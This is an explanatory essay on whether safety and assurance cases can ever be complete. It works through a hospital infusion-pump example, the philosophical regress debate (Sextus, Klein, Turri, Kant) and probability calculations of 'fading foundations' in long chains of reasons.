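# Can a safety argument ever be complete? Bounded and open-ended safety cases

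## What a safety case is, and four things "complete" can mean

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. British operators of nuclear plants, petrochemical works and railways write safety cases, as do suppliers of military equipment. A regulator or responsible official reads the case and decides whether the system may go into service. Engineers use the wider term "assurance case" for the same kind of argument about another critical property, such as security.

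Many authors borrow their definition from the UK Ministry of Defence. The Ministry's online safety manual repeats it in ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024): a safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is "safe for a given ...". The claim is therefore limited to a particular use and setting. The maker of a medical pump, for example, argues that it is safe on a hospital ward when trained nurses use it, and would need a different argument for a patient's home.

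### The parts of the argument

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the alarm sounds when the flow stops". The top claim is the one the decision-maker cares about. The author supports it with narrower subclaims, and supports those with still narrower ones, until evidence such as test results, analyses and maintenance records can support the subclaims directly. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, distinguishes reasoning steps, which go from subclaims to the claim above them, from evidential steps, which go from evidence to a subclaim.

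The argument also depends on context and assumptions. Context defines the terms, such as which version of the pump is meant and what counts as "safe enough". An assumption is a statement that the author relies on without supporting it in the case. Rushby's example is an aircraft system that engineers have shown to be safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two. To conclude that the system is safe in operation, they must assume that it has no other mode.

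Most steps in most cases are inductive, meaning the support makes the claim likely but does not guarantee it. ASEMS ranks deductive arguments first, inductive ones second, and appeals to expert judgement or custom last. Rushby goes further and proposes that every reasoning step be deductive, so that the only doubt in a case is about whether the evidence supports the lowest subclaims. He calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether engineers can follow it in practice.

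Authors usually draw the argument as a diagram, with the top claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two dominant notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed by researchers at the University of York, and Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), developed by the consultancy Adelard. GSN users call a claim a "goal" and a piece of evidence a "solution". GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions, justifications and the strategy behind a step, which basic CAE lacks (Inge, Gardner and Brooking, *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems*, 2024). Rushby finds the diagrams much alike, apart from the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows. He sees a larger difference in emphasis, with CAE users putting more work into the text that justifies each step and GSN users putting more into the overall structure. An author can express any of the arguments below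 in either notation.

### From reactors to other industries

Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation. A reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957, and in 1959 the government set up a Nuclear Installations Inspectorate. The inspectorate's staff assessed proposed plants for safety and inspected them during construction and operation, according to *Licensing and regulatory control of thermal power reactors in the United Kingdom*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal introduction of the safety case in the nuclear industry to 1965.

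The idea spread to other industries after major accidents. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. Two years later an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. After a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin in 1976, the European Community began to require a "safety report" from hazardous sites. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry.

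Rushby notes that reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade, but much else changed offshore after Piper Alpha. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews practice in six British industries and points to a lack of evidence about how well safety cases work. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of procurement in 1996. Interest has since spread to medical devices, including infusion pumps, and from 2024 to the most capable AI models.

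### A hospital infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate. A doctor prescribes the rate, a nurse keys it in, and a small computer called the controller drives the motor. The one strict requirement is that the controller must never exceed the set dose rate. This hospital example is adapted from the worked safety case for an insulin pump in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), and its test figures are invented.

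| Part | In the pump case |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The pump is safe enough for routine use with adult patients on a hospital ward. |
| Context | "The pump" means one model running one version of its software. "Safe enough" means that the maker has reduced the risk from every hazard in the hazard log as low as is reasonably practicable. |
| Reasoning step | Split over hazards: the pump is safe enough if the maker has dealt with each hazard in the log. |
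| Subclaim: overdose | The patient does not receive the drug faster than the doctor prescribed. |
| Subclaim: underdose | An alarm sounds in time if the flow slows or stops. |
| Subclaim: infection | The pump and its tubing do not infect the patient. |
| Evidence | For overdose, 2,000 infusions on a test bench, in none of which the delivered rate exceeded the set rate. For the other two, alarm tests and sterility tests. |
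| Assumption | The nurse keys in the rate that the doctor prescribed. |

A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to harm, and the hazard log is the maker's running list of hazards. "As low as reasonably practicable" is the usual British legal test. It takes cost into account, and the effort to reduce a risk should be in proportion to that risk.

The overdose branch needs both the tests and the assumption. The tests support the statement that the delivered rate never exceeds the set rate, and the assumption is that the set rate equals the prescribed rate. Together they give the subclaim that the delivered rate never exceeds the prescribed rate. Without the assumption, the subclaim doesn't follow. If the nurse enters 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5, the controller can work perfectly while the patient receives ten times the intended dose.

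### Four senses of "complete"

People who write guidance on safety cases ask for complete ones. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, wrote its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) to promote cases that are "complete, coherent and proportionate". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates British nuclear sites, lists "complete" among the nine qualities of an adequate case. The word can mean at least four things, and a case that is complete in one sense may be far from complete in another.

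A case is **structurally complete** when every branch ends in evidence, a declared assumption or a doubt that the decision-maker has accepted. The pump case meets this standard. A reader can check this largely by following the diagram from top to bottom, with little knowledge of pumps. The standard GSN method also stops at this point. In Hawkins's summary, the author keeps dividing claims until each one can be supported by a direct reference to evidence.

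A case is **complete in coverage** if it has considered every hazard and every objection. Inspectors expect something close to this under *Safety cases*, the guide ONR introduced in 2026, which requires a case to deal with all activities, modes of operation, faults and hazards. Hawkins's insulin pump example shows how a tidy case can fail this test. The pump's hazard log lists dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar and infection, but experience with earlier pumps then reveals a fourth hazard, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. The hospital case could also miss a hazard. All three of its branches would still end in evidence, and nothing in the diagram would show that a fourth was missing.

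Hawkins responds by adding the allergy to the log and arguing that competent people searched rigorously for hazards and that users have a working procedure for reporting new ones. These are good reasons to trust the log, but they don't show that it is complete. If the search had shown that, the reporting procedure would be pointless. Rushby makes the general point that anyone who tries to think of everything that could go wrong must explore "potentially infinite spaces with only finite resources".

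All 14 people aboard a Royal Air Force Nimrod died when it was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, and the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed the key dangers. He also complained of safety cases so long that trivial hazards got the same attention as catastrophic ones, so a longer case would not have helped. Similarly, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the new nuclear guide as a simpler replacement for two older ones.

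A case can also have complete coverage before its structure is complete. Early in development, the pump's maker might have listed every hazard, including allergy, before running any tests. The case would then contain claims with nothing yet to support them. SCSC calls these "aspirational" claims and warns reviewers to make sure they do not become self-fulfilling.

**Sufficient for a decision.** A case is sufficient when it justifies acting now, even if inquiry continues. Sufficiency depends on the action. If the hospital wants to train nurses on pumps that contain salt water, with no patient attached, the case would suffice even with the infection branch blank, but it would not justify connecting the same pump to a patient. A structurally complete case can also be insufficient. If the maker had run ten bench infusions instead of 2,000, the overdose branch would still end in evidence, but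 no sensible hospital would act on the case.

This sense of "complete" matters most to people working to a schedule. Under ASEMS, the project team takes expert advice and decides when it is confident enough "to stop further analysis". A team may pass a milestone with some safety information missing if it sets limits on use. It must consider how to enforce those limits and whether they might interact and make things worse.

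A **final** case is one that no later information could rightly reopen. People might still demand another look out of nerves or self-interest, but they would have no good reason to. Suppose the team that wrote the pump case considered keying errors and set them aside because a survey of wards had found almost none. A year later, an audit finds that nurses on night shifts mistype one rate in every few hundred. The team had answered the objection reasonably with the evidence available, and the hospital was right to act on that answer, but the overdose branch has now lost its support. So even a case that had considered every objection might not be final, because the answer to an old objection can change.

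Conversely, anyone who claims that a safety case is final is also claiming that it overlooks no hazard serious enough to change the decision, because discovering one would be a good reason to reopen the case.

### Bounded and open-ended cases

A bounded case is fixed at a date and contains the claim that, for the stated system, use and environment, nothing further needs to be examined. This implies structural completeness, coverage within the stated bounds, and sufficiency for the decision. In its strongest form, the claim also implies finality, because if nothing about this pump on this ward remains to be examined, no later discovery about it should matter.

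An open-ended case has provisional conclusions and a standing procedure for taking in new objections and evidence. Its author claims that the case is sufficient for today's decision and, normally, that each branch ends somewhere. She treats coverage as a working judgement and does not claim finality.

The two authors could agree on every row of the pump table. The first would add a date and a statement that the hazard log is complete. The second would add the date, a form for nurses to report anything unexpected, the name of the person who must read the forms, and a rule for withdrawing the pump.

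Official practice combines elements of both. Ministry of Defence officials sign a safety case report, which ASEMS describes as a snapshot of the case at a milestone. The case itself stays live, and ASEMS tells project teams to keep trying to refute it for as long as the system exists. ONR asks for a complete case with stated limits to its validity, and for a periodic review, normally at least every ten years.

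Such reviews do not show which author is right, because people reopen cases for two different reasons. Sometimes the subject has changed, for example because the pump has new software or the hospital has moved it to a children's ward. The bounded case's author can easily accept this, since a changed pump needs a new case and the old case may still be good for the old pump. At other times the pump and the ward have not changed, but people have learned something about them, as in the audit of the night shifts. She then has to argue that a better case would have included this information from the start or clearly stated that it was missing.

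Someone who makes an open-ended case faces a different difficulty. If any new objection can reopen the argument, she must explain to the hospital why it is entitled to connect the pump to a patient this afternoon. The question is whether an argument about a real system, with carefully drawn bounds, can ever justify the claim that nothing further needs to be examined, or whether anyone can justify only a decision to act while the inquiry stays open.

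## Why every reason invites a further reason

Suppose an inspector accepts the structure of the pump's safety case but asks why she should believe the evidence at the bottom of the overdose branch. The manufacturer's engineer answers each of her questions.

1. Why believe that the pump never delivers faster than the set rate? Because it never did so in 2,000 infusions on the test bench.
2. Why believe the bench figures? Because the liquid ran into a beaker on an electronic balance, and a technician worked out each rate from the weight and the time.
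3. Why trust the balance? Because a calibration laboratory checked it against a set of reference weights.
4. Why trust the reference weights? Because another laboratory compared them with better ones.

The engineer can cite the second laboratory's own standards, and then whatever supports those. He can stop and say that everyone in the trade accepts these certificates. Or he can say that the balance must be right because its readings matched the settings of one of the company's own pumps, but this is circular because the balance is also the evidence that the pump is accurate.

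### Agrippa's trilemma

Philosophers call this three-way problem Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient sceptic. The classic text is *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE. He lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead a person to suspend judgement. Two of them give reasons to question a claim, namely that people disagree and that things appear differently to different observers. The other three describe how an attempt to justify the claim can fail: the proof needs a further proof, and so on without end; the speaker takes something for granted; or the proof depends on the claim in dispute.

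The pump's maker assumes that nurses key in the prescribed rate. Sextus has three replies to such an assumption. First, anyone has an equal right to assume the opposite. Second, if the assumption is false, everything built on it is unsound, and if it is true, the maker makes it look suspect by assuming it when he could have proved it. Third, if an assumption can support a conclusion, he could just as well assume the conclusion itself.

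The maker has a fair answer to the last of these. He declares the assumption about nurses so that the hospital, which can watch its own nurses, will check it. Assuming outright that the pump is safe would give the hospital nothing to check. But the hospital's check then needs its own justification. If it audits its wards, the inspector can ask why she should trust the audit.

Sextus concludes that nobody has grounds to say whether the pump is safe or dangerous. The maker can't avoid this problem by claiming only a reasonable belief instead of knowledge, because sceptics of this school also questioned whether belief is rational, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014). Meanwhile, the hospital has a patient who needs the drug, and not using the pump is also a decision.

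### Foundations, coherence and endless reasons

Anyone who rejects the sceptical conclusion has to show that at least one of the three outcomes is harmless. Peter Klein's *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning* (2007) compares the three attempts to do this and defends the least popular.

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs have support that does not come from any other belief. Aristotle took this view and traced the starting points of knowledge to perception, memory and experience. Many of his modern successors are reliabilists, who say that a belief has support when a reliable process produced it. In the pump case, a foundationalist might stop at the technician's belief that the display read 5.00 grams, and hardly anyone would ask her for a reason. But her belief is about the display. To infer how much liquid left the pump, the engineer needs the premise that the balance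 was accurate. Klein mentions this as a general complaint about foundationalism, that there seems to be no good way to get from the basic claims to most of what people ordinarily think they know.

Coherentists allow beliefs to support one another. In the crude version, support passes round a circle from belief to belief. Klein compares this to basketball players passing a ball round a ring, which leaves unexplained where the ball came from. In the better version, which Laurence BonJour defended, a whole set of beliefs has support because its members fit together, and each belief has support because it belongs to the set. The engineer might point out that the balance readings agree with the count of motor turns, with the volume missing from the drug bags and with last year's trials. Engineers do reason this way, and agreement among separate measurements is good evidence, but the inspector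 can still ask whether sets of agreeing measurements tend to be right. Ernest Sosa argued on similar grounds that this kind of coherentism has the same form as foundationalism, with "belongs to a coherent set" as the property that makes a belief basic.

Infinitists say that the chain of reasons has no end and never repeats. Aristotle dismissed the idea, and so did nearly everyone after him until Klein began publishing defences of it in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, which Klein wrote with John Turri, still describes it as a minority view.

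### Klein's argument by elimination

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in steps one version of Klein's argument about which chains of reasons can strengthen a belief that someone has legitimately challenged.

1. Unless the sceptic is right that no chain can do it, either the coherentist, the foundationalist or the infinitist has the correct answer.
2. The sceptic is wrong.
3. The coherentist is wrong, because circular reasoning cannot strengthen a belief.
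4. The foundationalist is wrong, because a chain that stops has stopped at an arbitrary point.
5. So the infinitist is right.

Step 1 is a matter of logic, because a chain of reasons either repeats or doesn't, and if it doesn't, it either ends or goes on forever. Step 2 is an assumption, so the argument gives a reader who sides with Sextus no reason to accept its conclusion.

Step 3 is less strict than it looks, because Klein lets two claims support each other on different occasions. Someone who wonders whether Jones owns a car may learn that he owns a Ford, and on another day the fact that he owns a car may help to show that he owns a Ford. Similarly, the maker's technicians may test a new pump with a trusted balance and later test a suspect balance with a trusted pump, but they may not use both tests to settle the same doubt.

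Most of the dispute is over step 4, which Klein supports with an imaginary conversation. Fred, a foundationalist, traces his reasons back to a basic belief and stops. Sally, a sceptic, asks why he may stop there. Fred says that the belief has a property that marks it as basic, such as being a report of a sensation. Sally asks whether beliefs with that property are likely to be true. If Fred says no, or that the chances are even, he should not rest anything on the belief. If he says yes, he has given a further reason for it, and the chain continues past the point where he said it stopped. To show that the property matters, Klein invents a "Wednesday foundationalist", who treats any belief acquired on a Wednesday as basic. No one holds this view, because no one thinks such beliefs are especially likely to be true. The engineer who stops at an accredited laboratory's certificate is in Fred's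 position. The inspector can ask for evidence that accredited laboratories make fewer mistakes than others, and if they don't, the accreditation is no reason to stop.

Foundationalists reply that Fred's basic belief may have all the support it needs even if Fred cannot say what that support is. William Alston pressed this distinction between being justified and being able to show it. Klein accepts the distinction and grants that people who sort chicks by sex know which are which without being able to give reasons. But his argument is about a more demanding kind of knowledge, held by someone who has examined her beliefs and can defend them.

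Infinitism therefore covers less of knowledge in general than the argument first suggests, but it does cover safety cases, because the maker writes the case for an inspector who is entitled to ask questions. A technician might always be able to spot a faulty pump without knowing how he does it. He would know something useful, but the maker could include it in the case only by adding a reason to trust him, such as a record of how often he had been right.

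Klein also admits that every chain of reasons anyone gives comes to an end. "We get tired. We have to eat," he writes, and sometimes we have satisfied the people who were asking. The context decides how many reasons are enough. He objects that foundationalists treat a stopping point that is almost always legitimate as one that always is. When Wittgenstein was writing in the middle of the twentieth century, "I have never been on the moon" needed no defence. It's now easy to imagine circumstances in which someone could properly ask for one. A calibration certificate is likewise a normal place to stop, until it emerges that the laboratory has been signing certificates without examining the instruments. Klein holds that if the engineer then has no further reason to offer, the original claim loses the support it had gained.

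### Adequate and complete justification

Jeremy Fantl defended infinitism in 2003 with a different argument, which Turri sets out and attacks in *Foundationalism for Modest Infinitists*. Fantl starts from two features that he thinks any theory of justification must explain. Justification comes in degrees, so a person can have more or less of it for the same claim. It can also be complete, meaning that nothing could increase it. Complete justification is more than adequate justification, which is the minimum needed for knowledge.

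For an infinitist, justification comes in degrees because, other things being equal, a longer series of reasons gives more of it. Fantl holds that complete justification requires an "infinite array" of reasons, in which the person has another endless series available for every possible challenge to the claim, to any reason in the chain or to any inference between them. No one ever has this for anything, and Fantl accepts that complete justification is therefore never reached.

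He then argues that no foundationalist can explain both features. Some foundationalists say that basic reasons justify themselves simply by being true, as "I am thinking" seems to. But truth is all or nothing, so it cannot account for degrees. Others say that a basic reason needs some further property, such as coming from a reliable source. Reliability does have degrees, but then the justification is never complete, because even if the source were perfectly reliable, a person who learned this would be better justified.

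Turri gives the foundationalist four replies to Fantl, any one of which would be enough. First, truth might come in degrees, as it does in fuzzy logic. Second, a basic truth might give adequate justification by itself, and more as the person becomes more fully aware of it. Third, a foundationalist who relies on a property beyond truth can separate how strongly someone believes a claim from how firmly the belief is fixed. Learning that the source is perfectly reliable would then entitle the believer to hold the belief more firmly, even if she already believed it fully. Fourth, such a foundationalist can say that a claim is completely justified when infinitely many separate reasons would each have been adequate. Turri also doubts that complete justification is as rare as Fantl thinks, citing his own absolute certainty that he exists.

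Turri seems right that the two features do not settle the matter in favour of infinitism. But his replies do little to help an author who wants to call a safety case finished. A claim such as "the balance was accurate in March" does not justify itself in the way that "I am thinking" may. The replies that could apply to the balance require an unlimited supply of further reasons for complete justification. A maker with finite evidence can hope for adequate justification, which is the closest this debate comes to a case that is sufficient for a decision.

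### The finite-mind objection

Aristotle objected that no one can get to the end of an infinite series of reasons, because each inference takes time and human lives are finite. Klein replies that no one has to, because the reasons only need to be available, as money in a bank account is available to someone who could withdraw it, even if she has forgotten it is there. For example, a person who cannot say why she thinks Helena is the capital of Montana still has a reason available if she would look it up in an almanac when asked.

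Critics ask for a single example of an endless chain of reasons. People rarely have to give more than about ten reasons in ordinary conversation, so there is little evidence that an endless chain lies behind each ordinary belief. Endless chains are also easy to build. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a recipe that produces one in favour of any claim P. The first reason is "Q, and if Q then P", the next is "R, and if R then all of that", and so on with a new letter each time. The same recipe works for the denial of P, so length alone doesn't distinguish a good chain from a bad one. Critics suspect that a foundationalist could also use whatever does distinguish them.

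Another difficulty is that someone can have a good reason for a belief without basing the belief on it. Suppose the engineer trusts the balance because it was expensive, while a sound calibration certificate lies unread in a drawer. If Klein says that a well-founded belief must rest on every reason in the endless chain, he again requires something no finite mind could do. If he says that it must rest only on the few reasons the engineer has given, then the belief would also count as well-founded for an engineer who had guessed those reasons.

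In *An Infinitist Account of Doxastic Justification*, Turri develops this point with the example of Samira, who knows something and has given three reasons for it. Infinitely many chains begin with the same three reasons, and some of them go wrong at the fourth. The pump is an ordinary example. Its bench results, balance and certificate may be backed by a careful comparison of weights or by figures a clerk copied from last year, and the file would be identical up to the third step in either case.

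Turri suggests an answer for the infinitist. Samira is on the right path if she produced her reasons through sound habits of thought, the same habits that a foundationalist or coherentist would appeal to. This excludes the guesser. It also means that the quality of a finite chain depends partly on the people who made it, so an inspector can't judge it from the diagram alone.

### The missing starting point

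The older objection is that an endless chain of reasons has no source of support. Carl Ginet, a foundationalist, says that inference can transfer justification but cannot create it. Jonathan Dancy similarly argues that if A is justified only if B is, and B only if C is, then nobody has yet shown that anything is justified.

*Infinitism*, Klein's chapter in a companion to epistemology, argues that giving a reason for a belief creates support for it, even if the reason does not yet have that support itself. A reviewer asked whether a belief could gain anything from a reason that no reliable process had produced and that the believer had no grounds for thinking true. The reviewer thought this completely implausible. Klein answered that the belief could gain some support this way, but that it would fall short of knowledge.

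How serious the objection is depends on what infinitism is meant to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that an endless series is not a fault in itself. Every natural number has a successor, and almost nobody considers that a problem. But an endless series can be a fault in a particular theory, because of the theory's subject or what its author set out to explain. If infinitists want to explain how beliefs come to have any support at all, the reviewer is right to be dissatisfied. Bench figures from a balance that nobody has any reason to trust give the hospital no evidence about overdoses, however promptly the maker cites them. If infinitists want to describe what reasons a person owes someone who questions her, the objection matters much less, because questioners normally accept many claims before they begin. Some philosophers have since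 turned the dispute into a calculation of how much probability an endless chain can pass on.

Even on that second reading, infinitism has the problem that foundationalists and coherentists can accept Klein's best point, which is that a person can always improve her position by answering one more question. A foundationalist can say that the technician's sight of the display gives her belief some support, and that the calibration record gives the measurement more. A coherentist can say that another measurement that agrees with the rest strengthens the whole set. Turri (2009), in *On the regress argument for infinitism*, argues that a foundationalist can raise the credibility of a questioned claim just as well as an infinitist can, and can even allow endless chains of reasons. Fred gets into trouble with Sally because he says that his basic belief needs no reason, whereas a less strict foundationalist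 would welcome her question and answer it.

Klein makes a good argument against declaring any particular reason closed to questions, and supporters of all three theories can accept it, though he has not shown that infinitism is the best of them. Someone writing an open-ended safety case needs only that argument and doesn't have to believe that an endless supply of reasons exists.

### Kant on a series set as a task

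Immanuel Kant worked out a similarly modest position in 1781, though about a different sort of series. According to a review of Marcus Willaschek's *Kant on the Sources of Metaphysics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kantian reason is satisfied only by an answer that leaves no further "Why?" to ask. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant explains how this need misleads people. When they see that something depends on a condition, such as a cause, an earlier moment or a part, they infer that the complete series of its conditions must already exist. They then argue about whether the series is finite or infinite.

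Kant rejects the inference for anything we meet in experience. When we find something that depends on a condition, the search back through its conditions is "set us as a task", but the complete series is not given to us along with the thing. He turns reason's demand into a rule that we keep looking for the next condition and never treat anything we reach as if it depended on nothing. He calls the rule "regulative" because it concerns how to conduct the search. It does not tell us how long the series is, because it is not a "constitutive" principle, which would describe the object itself.

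Kant then distinguishes two kinds of search. Someone who divides a lump of matter starts with the whole lump, including all its possible parts, so the division goes on *in infinitum*, to infinity. Someone who traces a family starts with only its living members. She has never found an ancestor without parents, so she must keep looking, but she can't assume that the line of ancestors is infinite. Kant says this search goes on *in indefinitum*, indefinitely far, and that we must search for further progenitors, "though not indeed to presuppose them".

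The engineer's chain of weights and laboratories is like the family in that each certificate leads back to an earlier comparison, and nobody starts with the full set. Klein needs an endless series of reasons to be available, which is why his critics can demand an example. An author who follows Kant's rule, however, makes no claim about how many reasons there are. She can allow that her chain may have a last link and that her hazard log may already be complete. She doesn't claim that either is so, because failing to find another reason or hazard doesn't show that none exists.

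Kant's lump of matter has definite edges but can be divided without end. A bounded safety case can have a similar problem. A manufacturer can limit its claim to one pump, one software version and one kind of ward, and still find no last question within those limits.

The comparison with engineering fails in several places. Kant is writing about the conditions that things depend on, as a woman's existence depends on her grandmother. A safety case gives reasons for believing claims, such as a calibration record that supports a reading. An argument about conditions does not automatically apply to reasons.

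Kant's grounds for the rule fit safety cases less well. He thinks that objects in space and time are appearances, with no existence apart from possible experience, and that a series of their conditions exists only in the course of tracing it. He can therefore say that the series is in itself neither finite nor infinite. But a hazard such as an allergenic material in the pump will harm patients whether or not anyone has looked for it. The pump has a definite number of serious hazards, and its maker could list them all without being able to tell that he had. Someone writing an open-ended case can borrow Kant's rule, but has to defend it by appealing instead to the limits of what the evidence can show.

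Kant's inquirer has no deadline. Suppose the pump would hurt someone only if it ran at least 10% too fast. An error of one part in a million in a reference weight could not change the hospital's decision, and money spent on reducing that error would be better spent on observing how nurses enter rates. Kant gives no advice about when a search is no longer worth the effort. Klein says that context determines how many reasons are enough, but leaves the details for another occasion. Charles Sanders Peirce and others proposed rules for ending an inquiry, and the hospital needs such a rule if it is to connect the pump this afternoon.

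## How much support a very long chain of reasons can give

The inspector's next question about the pump is worth pursuing only if the answer could change what the hospital does. One can calculate how much difference the answer could make by putting a probability on each step of the chain. Two eminent philosophers tried this calculation in the twentieth century and made the same mistake.

### The dispute between Lewis and Reichenbach

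The American philosopher Clarence Irving Lewis argued in 1929 that our knowledge of nature is only probable, but that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. When people call a claim probable, he said, they mean that it is probable given some reason. If that reason is only probable, it needs a further reason, and the chain has to end in a certainty.

Suppose a claim has a probability of 3/4 given its reason, that reason has a probability of 3/4 given the next one, and so on. Lewis would multiply these fractions, getting 9/16 after two links, less than 6% after ten, and zero for an endless chain. Since some claims plainly are probable, he concluded that their chains must end in something certain.

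Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, disagreed with Lewis. He described knowledge as "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space". The two men argued for more than twenty years and were still arguing at a symposium in December 1951. Lewis said that probabilities can't all rest on one another: "unless some of them can stand up alone, they will all fall flat".

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace the dispute through letters and papers and show that Lewis left out part of the rule of total probability. According to this rule, a claim can be true in two ways, with its reason true or with its reason false, and its probability is the sum of the two:

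P(claim) = P(claim given the reason) × P(reason) + P(claim given that the reason is false) × P(reason is false)

Suppose a technician believes that an old pump works, on the grounds that the maker probably serviced it last year. Three-quarters of serviced pumps work, and the chance that this one was serviced is 0.8. Lewis would multiply these to get a 0.6 chance that the pump works. But three-eighths of unserviced pumps also work, which adds 3/8 × 0.2, or 0.075, so the correct probability is 0.675.

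Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in a 1948 book. Reichenbach pointed it out in a letter the following March, and Russell admitted it in April. Lewis did not concede. He doubted that an endless chain could converge to any value except zero, even with the missing term restored, and he challenged Reichenbach to prove that it could. Reichenbach died in 1953 without doing so.

### The sum of an endless chain

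More than fifty years later, Peijnenburg argued in *Infinitism Regained* that many endless chains of probable reasons do give a definite result. In the simplest case, every link has the same strength. Let *a* be the probability of a claim given that its reason is true, and *b* its probability given that the reason is false. The reason supports the claim if *a* is greater than *b*. Call the successive reasons R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on.

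1. By the rule of total probability, P(claim) = *a* × P(R₁) + *b* × (1 − P(R₁)). This rearranges to *b* + (*a* − *b*) × P(R₁).
2. In the same way, P(R₁) = *b* + (*a* − *b*) × P(R₂). Putting this into the first line gives P(claim) = *b* + *b*(*a* − *b*) + (*a* − *b*)² × P(R₂).
3. After *k* links, P(claim) = *b* + *b*(*a* − *b*) + … + *b*(*a* − *b*)ᵏ⁻¹ + (*a* − *b*)ᵏ × P(Rₖ).
4. Unless *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, *a* − *b* is less than 1, so (*a* − *b*)ᵏ shrinks towards zero as the chain grows. The last term vanishes, whatever the probability of Rₖ. The other terms form a geometric series, which adds up to *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*).

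If *a* is 3/4 and *b* is 3/8, the endless chain gives 3/8 divided by 5/8, or 3/5, so Lewis was wrong. Atkinson and Peijnenburg also work through a chain whose links differ in strength and get 3/4.

The last reason in a finite chain, Rₖ, is its foundation. The foundation's weight is (*a* − *b*)ᵏ, the amount by which the claim's probability would rise if Rₖ went from certainly false to certainly true. With the figures just used, the weight is 0.375 after one link, about 0.007 after five and about 0.00005 after ten. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this decline "fading foundations".

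Ginet objects that such a chain has no source of support. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply by comparing it to an endless line of people passing buckets of water towards a fire. If each person can get water only from the next, nobody ever dips a bucket in a lake and the fire keeps burning. But rain might fill a bucket somewhere along the line. Similarly, when *b* is greater than zero, a claim has some chance of being true even if the reason offered for it is false, and these chances add up.

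Fading also provides a rule for when to stop. Someone who knows nothing about the foundation can calculate the claim's probability twice, first assuming the foundation is certainly false and then that it is certainly true. The correct value lies between the two results, and each added reason brings them closer together. If *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.45, a chain of four links puts the claim between 0.844 and 0.906. Anyone who needs no more precision than that can ignore the reasons further back. Klein appealed to context to settle where to stop, but here it depends on how much precision the questioner chooses and how strong the links are. She stops because the next reason can't make much difference, even if it is far from obvious.

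### When the foundation keeps its weight

The gap between *a* and *b* determines how quickly a foundation's influence fades. Atkinson and Peijnenburg's main example is a bacterium that has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if she didn't. The table compares this chain with the earlier one and with two in which each claim depends more heavily on its reason.

| Chain | Weight after 1 link | After 10 links | After 100 links | Value of the endless chain |
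|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 3/4, *b* = 3/8 | 0.375 | 0.00005 | practically 0 | 0.6 |
| Bacteria: *a* = 0.99, *b* = 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.8 |
| *a* = 0.999, *b* = 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | undetermined |

In a chain of identical links, the foundation's weight always shrinks towards zero as the chain grows, unless *a* is exactly 1 and *b* exactly 0. If the links differ, the foundation can keep some weight however long the chain becomes. This happens when *a* approaches 1 and *b* approaches 0 faster than 1/*n* shrinks, where *n* is the link's position counting back from the claim. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, the link nearest the claim has *a* = 11/12 and *b* = 1/6, the next has *a* = 35/36 and *b* = 1/12, and the values keep moving towards 1 and 0. The foundation's weight in this chain never falls below one half, so the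 claim's probability could be anything from 3/8 to 7/8, depending on how probable the foundation is.

The last row of the table is the purest form of strict deduction, where claim and reason are either both true or both false. Every statement in the chain then has the same probability, but without a foundation the chain doesn't determine what that probability is. Ordinary deductions often run in only one direction. "The pump passed every test" guarantees "the pump passed the alarm test", but a pump that failed some other test might still have passed the alarm test. In such cases *b* is above zero, and the conclusion can be more probable than the premise but never less. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that an endless chain of one-way deductions still needs a foundation.

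This explains the flaw in the recipe that produces an endless chain of reasons for any claim and another for its denial. Each reason in those chains entails the one before it, so the claim's support depends entirely on a foundation, which an endless chain doesn't have. In a chain of probable reasons, observation fixes *a* and *b*. If these values give the claim a probability of 3/5, its denial has a probability of 2/5, and nobody can simply invent a rival chain that makes the denial more probable.

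### Tight links in a safety case

Safety arguments tend to resemble the third row of the table. The subclaims are meant to be enough to establish the claim above them, which puts *a* close to 1. Often the claim has no other support, which puts *b* close to 0.

In the pump's calibration chain, if the reference weight is right, the balance will be right unless someone makes a mistake. If the reference weight is wrong, the balance will be wrong too, unless a second mistake cancels the first. Suppose that *a* is 0.999 and *b* is 0.001 at every link, and that ten links separate the balance from the first standard. The probability that the standard is right then has a weight of about 0.98 in the calculation. If the engineer is 90% sure of the standard, he can be about 89% sure of the balance. If he knows nothing about the standard, he can only say that the probability that the balance is right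 is between 0.01 and 0.99.

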